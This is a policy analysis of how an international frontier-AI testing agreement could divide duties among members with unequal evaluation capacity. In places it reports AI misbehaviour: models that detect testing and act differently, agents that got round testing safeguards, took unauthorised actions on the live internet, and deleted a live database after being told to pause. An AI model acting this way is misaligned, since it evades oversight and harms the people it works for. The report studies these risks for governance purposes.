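# Can an AI safety agreement work when most members cannot test frontier models?

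## What testing a frontier model takes, and what states have proposed

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them and offer them to users across much of the world. Before a release, the company or an outside party may carry out an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do, what it tends to do and whether its safeguards hold. In the autumn of 2026, several groups of governments called for outside evaluation of frontier models, and some want testing to be mandatory before release.

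Most of those governments could not do the testing themselves because they lack evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, model access, secure facilities and legal powers needed to evaluate frontier models and judge the results. An agreement that required every member to test would put most of them in breach immediately, while one that required only the capable members to test would leave the rest to take the results on trust. Whether a design between those two could work depends a good deal on what an evaluation involves, because some parts of the work are much harder to share than others.

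### The steps of an evaluation

Evaluators obtain the model, choose the threats to test for, build tasks, draw out the model's full ability, score the results, and judge what the results mean for release. These steps overlap in practice, and evaluators often return to an earlier one after a late surprise.

Obtaining the model is mostly a legal and diplomatic problem. Developers run most frontier models on their own servers, so nobody outside the company can reach an unreleased model without the company's permission. Pre-deployment access (an evaluator's access to a model before its release) varies in level. At the lowest level, the evaluator sends text and reads replies, with the product's filters switched on. A more useful level adds a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, a view of the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and permission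 to train it further. At the highest level, the evaluator holds a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and must run them on its own hardware and protect them from theft. Some developers publish their weights, but that helps an outside evaluator only from release day onwards. A host state, meaning a state where a frontier developer is based, can pass a law that compels access. Any other state depends on the developer's goodwill, the host's help, or whatever leverage its own market gives it.

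Next, the evaluators choose specific threats to test for, because nobody can test whether a model is "dangerous" in general. Whether it could help someone with a biology degree grow and spread a particular pathogen is closer to a testable question. Specialists write down the steps an attacker would have to take, find the one at which most attackers fail today, and ask whether the model would help them get past it. The same method works for a break-in at a power company, and for a model that escapes its operators' control, where the model itself is the attacker. This step needs hardly any computing power, but it does need virologists, chemists and security specialists. For some threats, it also needs classified knowledge of what real attackers have tried, which intelligence services share with few partners.

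The team then turns each route into tasks with outcomes it can check. The cheapest are sets of exam-style questions. For cyber attacks, engineers build a practice network containing a secret file, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the file's contents. For biology, researchers may randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or with an ordinary search engine, then compare how far the two groups get. Such a trial can take months and require a laboratory. Tasks also become less useful over time. Once a task reaches the internet, later models may learn the answer in training, and a task that every new model solves no longer shows differences between them. Evaluators therefore keep their best tasks secret and keep writing new ones, so a state must keep paying for this step.

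A model often does worse at first than it does in the hands of somebody who has worked with it for a month. So evaluators try to draw out its full ability, which the field calls elicitation. They give the model software tools, rewrite the instructions, let it work for longer and let it try again. The number of tries alone can change the verdict. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

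1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 5%, a run of 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success. That is the figure that matters to an attacker who can tell a good result from a bad one. An evaluator who can run only one attempt would report that the model nearly always fails, which would be accurate but quite misleading. A successful test shows that a model can do something, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it can't, and how much weaker depends on the evaluator's computing power, skill and level of access. Some recent models also detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would in use.

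Scoring is mechanical for the secret file, but a long written plan needs an expert to mark it, or a second model whose marks an expert checks. Someone also has to read the records of what the model did, because a zero may mean that it lacked the skill, that it refused, or that the practice network was broken. Scores also vary by chance. With *n* tasks and a true success rate of *p*, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 40 tasks and a rate of 50%, that is about 8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 65%. If another model scored 60% on 40 comparable tasks, the evaluators could not say with any confidence that it was more capable.

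Finally, somebody has to decide what the results mean for release. That person compares the score with a threshold set beforehand and judges how much the safeguards reduce the risk. A model capable of attacking a network may still be fit for release if experts spend weeks trying to get round its refusals and fail. The decision can reasonably differ between countries, because a model that automates attacks on old hospital software is a bigger problem where hospitals still use such software. This step needs less equipment than testing, but it does need people who can read a technical report sceptically, and a legal power to delay a release or restrict a model's domestic use.

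### The network of testing institutes

Several governments have given this work to specialised institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network's ten members are the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", a change the UK government attributed to evolving priorities and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology.

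NAAIMES is a technical forum whose members share knowledge about how to measure advanced AI and try to agree on good practice. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot demand a model from a developer, order a member to test one, or delay a release. Its member institutes also differ widely in what they can do, so membership does not prove capacity. An agreement on testing could borrow the network's methods but would need another source of authority.

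### Three proposals

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, headed by the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb. A day later, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The Call remains open to other leaders, so the count may change.

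The Call is a non-binding political appeal, and it is the most demanding of the three proposals on testing. Its signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They do not say who would make the testing mandatory, and none of them promises a law. They also want governments and regional organisations to give states in every part of the world "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". This could mean that every region builds its own testing institutes, or that most states receive results from institutes elsewhere. Finally, they ask United Nations members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

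Of the 20 countries at the launch, four have their own seat in NAAIMES (Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore) and eight share the European Union's. The other eight have no seat, including Norway, whose prime minister heads the list of signatories. Stanciuc named the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India as absent on 22 September. The strongest request for testing was therefore made without the two states where most frontier developers are based, and without the state that coordinates the testing network. The signatories also warned that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. This affects who should test, because a state that tested a frontier model in a badly isolated facility could cause the kind of incident it was trying to prevent.

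Seven weeks later, on 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and developers together in one declaration. The French presidency, the Élysée, published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a title that is harder to confuse with September's Call. The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch government's list, dated 10 November, has nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but only nine companies, because it omits Sakana AI. The wording also varies slightly. The French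 and Dutch versions include "verification" among the matters on which the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word from that passage.

The signatories of the Declaration agree to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The developers promise less on testing than the Call's signatories wanted. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate" and consistent with existing practices. They do not promise that this evaluation will happen before release. However, they commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which goes beyond anything in the Call.

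The Declaration has two provisions that are useful to states without testing capacity. The signatories recognise that NAAIMES can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. However, the findings a government most needs before a release, such as how far a model can assist with a biological weapon, are likely to be sensitive. The Declaration's wording on safety standards may matter more than either provision. The signatories want national authorities to have "established or recognized" these standards, so a state with no institute of its own could recognise those of a state that has one.

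Like the Call, the Declaration lacks legal force. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power, and pointed out that it contains no shared risk limits. The lack of shared limits is the more serious problem for an agreement on testing, because two governments can read the same score and reach opposite decisions in good faith. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Three large American companies therefore made commitments that their government has not endorsed.

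The most recent proposal has a name and, so far, no text. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always retain control over AI systems. The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it:

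- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The third guardrail, on testing, does not specify when the check takes place or what right of access the expert has. Details may follow soon, because the AI Security Institute is due to publish new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The guardrails do not mention countries that lack the capacity to test models, though Burnham separately offered the institute's expertise to other countries. As of early December, the Compact is one government's aim, and no other government has agreed to it.

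In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, Britain and Norway undertook to explore closer work on testing and evaluation between the UK institute and its Norwegian counterpart. They also undertook to look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other. This statement, too, creates no legal obligations.

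These proposals show a trade-off between strict demands and broad membership. The Call has the strictest demands and includes neither of the main host states. In Paris, several leading developers signed, but the promise on testing became conditional. The Compact is the only one of the three meant for a forum that includes both the United States and China, and its language on testing is the least substantial. This may be coincidence, since there are only three cases and one is unwritten, but it is what one would expect if the states with the most to give up are also the hardest to bring in.

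### The American and Chinese positions

The United States has asked the G20 for the opposite of the Call's third request. Before a two-day meeting in North Carolina that opened on 1 September 2026, a White House official said that Washington would press member countries not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) drew on a Reuters report and described the argument as procedural, with the administration offering no rules of its own and opposing any new institution that could write them. In earlier speeches, US officials based their case partly on innovation and partly on sovereignty. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could paralyse the technology, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser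 who co-hosted the North Carolina meeting, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

Other governments disagree. Canada signalled before the North Carolina meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety, and the European Union already has its AI Act in force. Stan also observed that the G20 cannot compel anyone, although national governments cite its agreed language when they act at home. An American success in Miami would therefore not prohibit anything, but it would make it harder to win support for a Manchester Compact that includes a new institution.

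The American objection, however, concerns only new international bodies. The United States belongs to NAAIMES, and an agreement that relied on existing national institutes would fall outside the objection as Washington has worded it. The administration might still not welcome such an agreement, since it stayed out of the Paris Declaration, which also creates no new body.

China's public position on institutions is nearly the opposite. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat, to coordinate rules and keep AI from becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies. The proposal emphasised sharing the technology with developing countries far more than having outsiders test models before release. China was absent from the Call on 22 September and from the Paris Declaration in November, and its embassy did not say whether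 it would attend the North Carolina meeting. China therefore favours an international organisation but has not yet accepted foreign evaluation of its models. Washington's refusal of a new body leaves open whether it would accept foreign evaluation of American models, and several American developers have said they will support independent evaluation.

### An example agreement

An invented agreement with 20 members helps illustrate the design choices. Two members are host states, which have frontier developers in their territory and can test frontier models. Four others can test but have no frontier developer in their territory. The remaining 14 are non-testing members, which cannot evaluate frontier models themselves. These numbers do not describe any actual treaty or list of signatories, and the example optimistically assumes that both host states have joined.

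Suppose that developers in the two host states release a total of six frontier models a year, and that the agreement requires each of its 20 members to evaluate every model before its release. The members would then have to perform 120 evaluations a year. Of these, 84 would fall to the 14 members that cannot test frontier models. The six testing members could perform the other 36 only if developers gave all six national teams access to each unreleased model, and the four testing members without a developer would need someone to compel or persuade the companies to grant that access. If the agreement adopts rules by a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, the non-testing members could pass this requirement even if all six testing members voted against it.

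## Working out which duties each member must be able to perform

The 84 impossible evaluations in the example agreement come from giving all 20 members the same job. If the drafters start by asking which members can test, they have nothing for the 14 non-testing members to do. But testing is only one part of keeping an unsafe model away from the public. Somebody also has to make the developer hand the model over and decide what the scores mean, and each country where people use the model needs a way to restrict it. A state's ability to test is a poor guide to its ability to do these other things. Britain has a well-regarded testing institute but cannot order an American company to give it a model, while a country with no institute may be able to bar a model from its hospitals. The drafters should therefore list the duties first, then work out which members must be able to perform each one.

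### Five duties

A host state must first make developers submit their models for testing, which requires a law that compels access and a rule about which models it covers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found that most use a threshold of training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The proposed thresholds run from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses the upper figure to identify models with systemic risk. The choice within this 10,000-fold range affects which states count as host states. A threshold of 10^25 covers a fairly small number of large companies, while 10^21 would also cover developers in many countries that nobody would place at the frontier.

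Most states lack the full evaluation capacity needed to run the tests. Even a state that hosts a developer does not strictly need this capacity, because it can order the developer to admit evaluators from another member.

How hard the results are to judge depends on whether someone must show that a model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe both positions. Righetti wants tests that would plainly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with its help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require the developer to supply positive evidence that the model is safe. A small ministry would probably find Righetti's evidence easier to use, because a developer's case for safety can be long and its flaws hard to find. But Miotti and Wasil's rule lets a ministry refuse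 a model simply because nobody has persuaded it that the model is safe.

Few countries seem ready to restrict a model's use at home, for instance by ordering cloud companies to withhold it or forbidding power companies to connect it to their control systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), drafted by a group of mainly Beijing-based researchers, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators and found that fewer than 30% of the countries, so seven at most, had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed. The researchers worked from public information up to the end of August 2026, so they may have missed unpublished arrangements, and they did not check whether the published ones work.

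The last duty is to refuse shelter to developers who avoid testing. A member does this by denying them registration, computing power or customers.

The World Internet Conference's researchers recommend dividing responsibility according to each actor's actual control over models and their applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. Applied to states, that principle gives roughly the division below. A host state with large data centres takes on the duties in the first two columns.

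| Duty | Host state | State with large data centres | State that only uses the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers submit models | Passes and enforces a law that applies before release | Makes data-centre operators report very large training runs | No duty, though it can make testing a condition of sale |
| Run the tests | Guarantees evaluators access; tests if it can | Offers secure computing power where evaluators need it | No duty for general hazards; supplies tasks on local conditions |
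| Judge the results | Decides whether the developer may release | Decides whether the model may run in its data centres | Decides whether and how people may use the model at home |
| Restrict use at home | Full duty | Full duty, including services that run from its territory | Full duty |
| Refuse shelter | Full duty | Full duty, and the one most likely to face a request | Full duty, mostly through company registration and sales |

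The middle column covers states that rent computing power to foreign developers. These states may have no evaluators, but they can notice a large training run because it occupies a lot of specialised hardware in one place for weeks. Scholefield and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that outsiders can detect, measure and cut off computing power in general, because it is a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain.

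### The best contributor, the weakest member and the sum

How members' efforts combine determines whether all of them must perform a duty well or only one. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described the ways efforts can combine to produce a public good, and Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett later extended this work to public goods shared between states. A good is public if one country's use of it leaves as much for the others and no country can be excluded from it.

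Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the distinction a compact form. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the efforts of *n* members. The probability that the whole system works then depends on one of three quantities:

- the largest single effort, max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- the smallest single effort, min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- the total, *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ

Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives an example of each. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines for American use, and the whole world could then use them, so the best contributor's effort was enough. Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, because the disease can spread worldwide again from a single surviving pocket. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the total of all countries' cuts, because a tonne of emissions does the same damage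 wherever it comes from.

How well testing works depends mostly on the best evaluator. If one competent institute finds that a model can guide an amateur through growing a pathogen, that finding holds for every member, and 19 repetitions would add little. A few repetitions help, because evaluators miss things. Suppose each team has a 60% chance of finding a given dangerous ability, and that teams succeed or fail independently. Two teams will find it 84% of the time, three teams 94%, and all six testing members 99.6%. Most of the gain comes from the second and third teams, so the agreement needs a few good evaluators who work separately, and it does not need the other 14 members to test.

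This holds only if the evaluators share their results and the other members believe them. (Whether they should believe them is a separate, hard question.) In the terms of *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a finding that a government keeps to itself is a club good, because others could use it without reducing the government's own use, but the government can exclude them. Governments are most likely to withhold findings on biological weapons or cyber attacks. A member that never receives these findings gains nothing from the best contributor's work, so a duty to test must come with a duty to share. The agreement must also settle who pays for the testing. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), subjects left the work to others most often when the outcome depended on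 the best contributor, and least often when it depended on the weakest.

Refusing shelter is a last defence, and it is only as reliable as the weakest member. A developer that can operate untested from one member's territory can reach users in the other 19 over the internet, however strict those members are. Barrett treats defence against bioterrorism in the same way, because a pathogen released by terrorists in one country threatens all the rest. In Varian's model, when the smallest effort decides the outcome, no member gains by doing more than the one that does least, so the stricter members have a reason to relax. Reliability also falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to contain a member for whom effort is difficult. Size makes no difference in the model if all members are alike, but the members of an agreement with 14 non-testing members are unequal.

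The comparison with disease eradication only partly holds, though. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's 2007 book of the same name, notes that the world could slow climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, because they emit so little. Similarly, a state without a very large data centre and the electricity to run it can offer little shelter to a company that wants to train a frontier model. It could still register a company, or host one that only sells access to a model trained elsewhere. For training, the weakest member that matters is therefore the weakest state with enough computing power. There are fewer such states than members, but some may be outside the agreement. Barrett doubts that a treaty is the right tool where success needs every country, because a treaty binds only those that join.

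Smallpox eradication is a partly encouraging precedent. Some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease, so success depended on help from others. International assistance of about $100 million ended a disease whose eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world. Yet the campaign was difficult to finance and very nearly failed (Barrett 2007, *The Smallpox Eradication Game*). An agreement on AI therefore cannot assume that rich members will strengthen the weakest member merely because they would benefit from doing so.

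Of the remaining duties, submission depends on the weakest host state, because a host with no submission law leaves all its developers untested. Restriction at home mainly protects the state that imposes it, but it also gives neighbours some benefit when it stops criminals from using a model to attack them. That benefit is more like a sum of each state's efforts. Judging produces a decision for one country, so each member has to do it for itself, though it can borrow most of the reasoning.

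### The calculation for 20 members

Suppose a developer is about to release an unsafe model, and the agreement works only if each of the 20 members blocks it. Give each of the six testing members a 98% chance of doing so and each of the other 14 a 90% chance. These figures are invented and probably generous. If the members succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them succeed is

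0.98^6 × 0.90^14 ≈ 0.89 × 0.23 ≈ 0.20

or about 20%. If only the two host states must act, the chance that both succeed is 0.98^2, or about 96%.

Training the weaker members would not close this gap. If all 14 reached 98%, the chance of 20 successes would still be only about 67%, and matching the two host states would require every member to be about 99.8% reliable. Most of the risk comes from the number of possible points of failure, so it makes sense to give as few members as possible a duty in which a single failure is fatal.

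The 20% figure depends heavily on the assumption that members fail independently. If they tended to fail together, for instance because the same misleading report fooled them all, the chance that all 20 succeed could rise as high as 90%, the reliability of a single non-testing member. If the failures instead fell on different members each time, the chance could drop to zero. The assumption hardly affects the 96% figure for the two host states, which stays between 96% and 98% whatever the pattern of failures.

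Requiring all 20 members to succeed is also too strict for some duties. On these figures, about 1.5 members on average would let the model through. If the harm stays in those one or two countries, the agreement has still protected the other 18 or 19, and few people would call that a failure. The requirement suits the duty to refuse shelter much better than it suits domestic restrictions.

Relying on two states has a weakness, however. If one host government loses interest and its reliability falls to 50%, the chance that both succeed falls to 49%, and the other 18 members can do nothing at the source to make up for it. This is plausible, since neither the United States nor China signed September's Call or the Paris Declaration. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) described a widening divide between the two over the summer's AI summits, with China aiming to build an alternative set of institutions.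 Blomquist and colleagues see a related problem in the gap between states that develop frontier AI and states that mostly use it, because a few decision-makers can end up determining how much the whole world cooperates on safety.

A non-testing member therefore has good reason to keep its own power to restrict a model, even if the host states carry the main duty. If the host misses 2% of unsafe models and the member's own restrictions fail to stop 10% of those, only 0.2% of unsafe models reach the member's public. This requires the member's check to be independent of the host's. A ministry that accepts the host's assessment will admit every unsafe model the host passed, which returns the risk to 2%.

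### Where the frontier developers are

Treating the United States and China as the only host states is a fair simplification for late 2026. The strongest closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers, come from American companies, and the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese. France, which has Mistral AI, and Japan, which has Sakana AI, could also count as host states, depending on where the agreement sets its threshold.

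*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses about a fast-moving industry, but if they are anywhere near right, an agreement that names its host states will need amending within a few years of being signed.

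### What sends duties back to non-testing members

Open-weight models are the biggest problem for the argument so far, which leaves most of the difficult work to two states and a few evaluators. A host state can block such a model before release, but no government can recall the copies once the developer has published the weights. The duty then passes from the host state to all 20 members, each of which has to limit misuse at home, and the relevant figure in the example moves from 96% towards 20%.

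How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the closed ones, and the estimates differ:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its general index of capability.
- For cyber skills alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.
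- Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and put it four to seven months behind in cyber skills, where earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.
- *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

The difference between public and private tests is a reason for some suspicion of the shortest estimates, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Even so, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will probably appear in a downloadable one within a year. If the agreement blocks the closed model and does nothing about open ones, it gives its members several months to prepare.

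According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models covered certain closed models but, as of August 2026, reportedly no open ones. The American testing institute, CAISI, has nevertheless evaluated one, GLM-5.2. It found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. Anyone who has the weights can also train away the remaining refusals.

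Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. No host state can protect a foreign hospital from such attacks. Somebody in the hospital's own country has to make sure it installs updates quickly, which is a duty of preparation more than of restriction. Restriction also gets harder with time, because models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less, as Epoch AI found in August 2025. A government can order a cloud company to remove a model, but it has no comparable control over a model running on somebody's home computer.

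Open weights do make outside testing easier. CAISI could test a Chinese model because it was free to download, and a non-testing member could do the same on a small scale with rented computers and a few local specialists. The results would come too late to stop the release, but in time for the member to warn its own hospitals and banks.

Members that cannot test frontier models would still have to do a smaller share of the work, because some tests depend on their languages. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language that made up very little of its training data. The six testing members may have nobody who speaks that language well enough to write the test or mark the answer. A member whose people speak it would have to supply the prompts and the people to mark the answers, even if another state runs the model. That member would need someone assigned to this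 work, but not a national testing institute.

Local infrastructure raises a similar difficulty, because the danger depends partly on what people connect a model to. In July 2025, according to the World Internet Conference's researchers, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. The platform responded by separating test databases from live ones, without changing the model. An evaluator in London cannot know that a water company abroad has just given an AI agent permission to change its pump settings. The water company's own government can find out much more easily, so each member has to do this part of the judging itself.

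Finally, new host states will appear. Suppose a developer in one of the 14 non-testing members starts to build a frontier model. The agreement then depends on three host states, and if the new one is 90% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed falls from 96% to about 86%. The agreement could prepare for this by assigning a host state's duties to any member where a company plans a training run above the threshold, instead of to named countries. That member would need its submission law in place well before then, since a parliament may take longer to pass one than the company takes to train the model.

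## Measuring how far members' testing capacity differs

The example agreement has six members that can test frontier models and 14 that cannot. In a real negotiation, somebody would have to decide which states belong in which group, and governments would have reasons to dispute the decision. A government might exaggerate its testing capacity to get early access to unreleased models, or understate it to avoid the cost of testing. The drafters therefore need an assessment that does not rely on self-reporting and is detailed enough to show which duties each state could take on.

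### The six components

An assessor can check evaluation capacity in six parts.

| Component | What the assessor asks | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Can the state's evaluators reach an unreleased model, how deeply, and who could end that access? | A law, a contract, or a record of earlier tests before release |
| Skilled staff | Who would write the tasks, run the model and mark the answers for each threat? | Named posts, including outside experts under contract |
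| Computing power | Can the state run the model many times, this year and next? | Its own machines or a contract for several years |
| Secure facilities | Can it protect the weights from theft and keep the model inside the test? | An inspection and a containment drill |
| Legal power to compel testing | Can it order a developer to submit a model and penalise a refusal? | The statute and the date it took effect |
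| Ability to interpret others' results | Could its officials find a flaw in another institute's report? | A trial on a report with known faults |

For each component, the assessor records whether the state holds it, borrows it or lacks it. A state borrows a component if somebody else can take it away. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study of 12 African evaluation projects. They treated computing power, data, funding and model access as under a team's control only if no provider could withdraw them at will during the funded period. They found that teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for the means to run them were never more than partly independent. They concede that this is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. All 12 projects used resources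 that would run out, so the assessor should record an end date for anything borrowed.

Model access and legal power are separate components because a state can have either without the other, even though a law can produce access. Britain's institute has tested unreleased models without any power to demand them. A state with a strict law may have nobody to enforce it against if no frontier developer has staff, customers or computers there.

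A list of hardware can also mislead. In one of the 12 projects, a team in Barcelona used a single ordinary graphics card to test an image model on pregnancy scans from hospitals in five African countries. The hospitals collected the scans but took no part in the design or analysis. They lacked expertise and a say in the study. Frontier models need far more computing power, but a state could build a large data centre and still have nobody to write the test tasks.

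An institute's staff can include people who are not on its payroll. For the joint exercises described below, the Australian government used researchers from five outside organisations, listed in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). An assessor should count such people if they have a contract and, for threats that involve secret material, a security clearance.

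Secure facilities have to prevent theft of the model and also stop it from acting outside the test environment, which evaluators call containment. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, so even an experienced institute can fail at containment. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, recommends strict controls on outside connections, continuous monitoring, clear limits on what an agent may do, and an independent review of serious incidents. An assessor could check the first two with a drill in which a harmless program inside the test network tries to reach an outside address. The assessor would measure how long the staff take to notice and stop it. Even a state with good scientists should not receive an unreleased model if it fails the drill.

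The ability to interpret others' results matters most for the 14 non-testing members, and it is probably the cheapest component to acquire. The members of NAAIMES have made interpretation a little easier by agreeing on what a good report contains. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they want evaluators to state what each evaluation is for, how they drew out the model's ability and how uncertain the result is, with headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. They have not agreed on how much to share or how flexible a report template should be. Even with a good template, readers need to assess reports sceptically, and the joint exercises produced some useful material for testing whether they can.

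### Why one total score misleads

Suppose the assessor scores each component from 0 to 5 and adds them up. One state gets 5 for everything except model access, where it gets 0. Its total is 25 out of 30, or 83%. Another gets 3 for everything, a total of 18, or 60%. The total puts the first state well ahead, although it cannot test a single unreleased model and the second can at least do a modest job. For the duty of running tests, capacity is closer to the lowest score than to the sum:

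min(*c*₁, …, *c*₆)

This is the weakest-member arithmetic of the previous section, applied within one state.

The minimum is too harsh for some duties, however. Britain scores 0 for legal power but has still been able to test models, because developers have mostly cooperated. A state with no model access can still judge someone else's report. The assessor should therefore keep all six entries and use the ones each duty needs. Running the tests takes access, staff, computing power and secure facilities. Making developers submit their models takes legal power. Judging the results takes the ability to interpret them, and acting on that judgement takes a separate power to restrict a model's use at home.

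Drafters can also use separate entries to see what a remedy would require. Suppose that four of the 14 non-testing members lack only model access. If the two host states passed laws that admitted those members' evaluators, the number of members able to test would rise from six to ten without anyone hiring staff or buying a computer. But if the four testing members without a frontier developer only borrow their access, a decision in the host states could reduce the six to two overnight. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's institute lost access to new models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026, after the White House asked developers to withhold them. That loss would barely have changed a total score for the institute's testing capacity.

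The World Internet Conference's researchers, who assessed 24 countries, also chose not to combine their results into a country score or ranking. They put each country in one of five tiers on every indicator, according to whether it had certain key arrangements. The indicator closest to running tests covers safety audits and red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for ways to make a model misbehave. Fewer than 40% of the countries, so nine at most, had reasonably stable arrangements for it.

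That number reflects the work of companies as well as governments, and the evidence on red-teaming includes developers' own reports on their models. A host state could therefore do well because its companies test their products, even if its government cannot check the results. The assessment is useful for finding common gaps, but it could not be the basis for deciding which members of an agreement must test.

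### What happened to the health preparedness scores

Public health provides a cautionary example, because experts scored countries' readiness for a pandemic shortly before one began. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the first Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100, based mostly on public documents. The average was about 40. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

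The World Health Organization had been running a different kind of assessment, the Joint External Evaluation, since 2016. A government volunteers and scores itself, then outside experts visit and agree on final scores from 1 to 5 for each indicator, in areas such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response. The visits ought to make the scores more reliable than a reading of documents would, but a government that could refuse the visit also has some influence over the result.

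During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States recorded more than a million deaths and the United Kingdom more than 200,000, while New Zealand, which had scored about 54 on the index, kept its death rate far lower. In 2020, Haider and colleagues reported in *Epidemiology & Infection* that neither the index nor the Joint External Evaluation scores correlated with how fast countries detected the disease or how many people died. In a larger study published in *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and territories, adjusting for factors such as age. They found no meaningful link between the preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and trust between people had a clearer link with lower infection rates.

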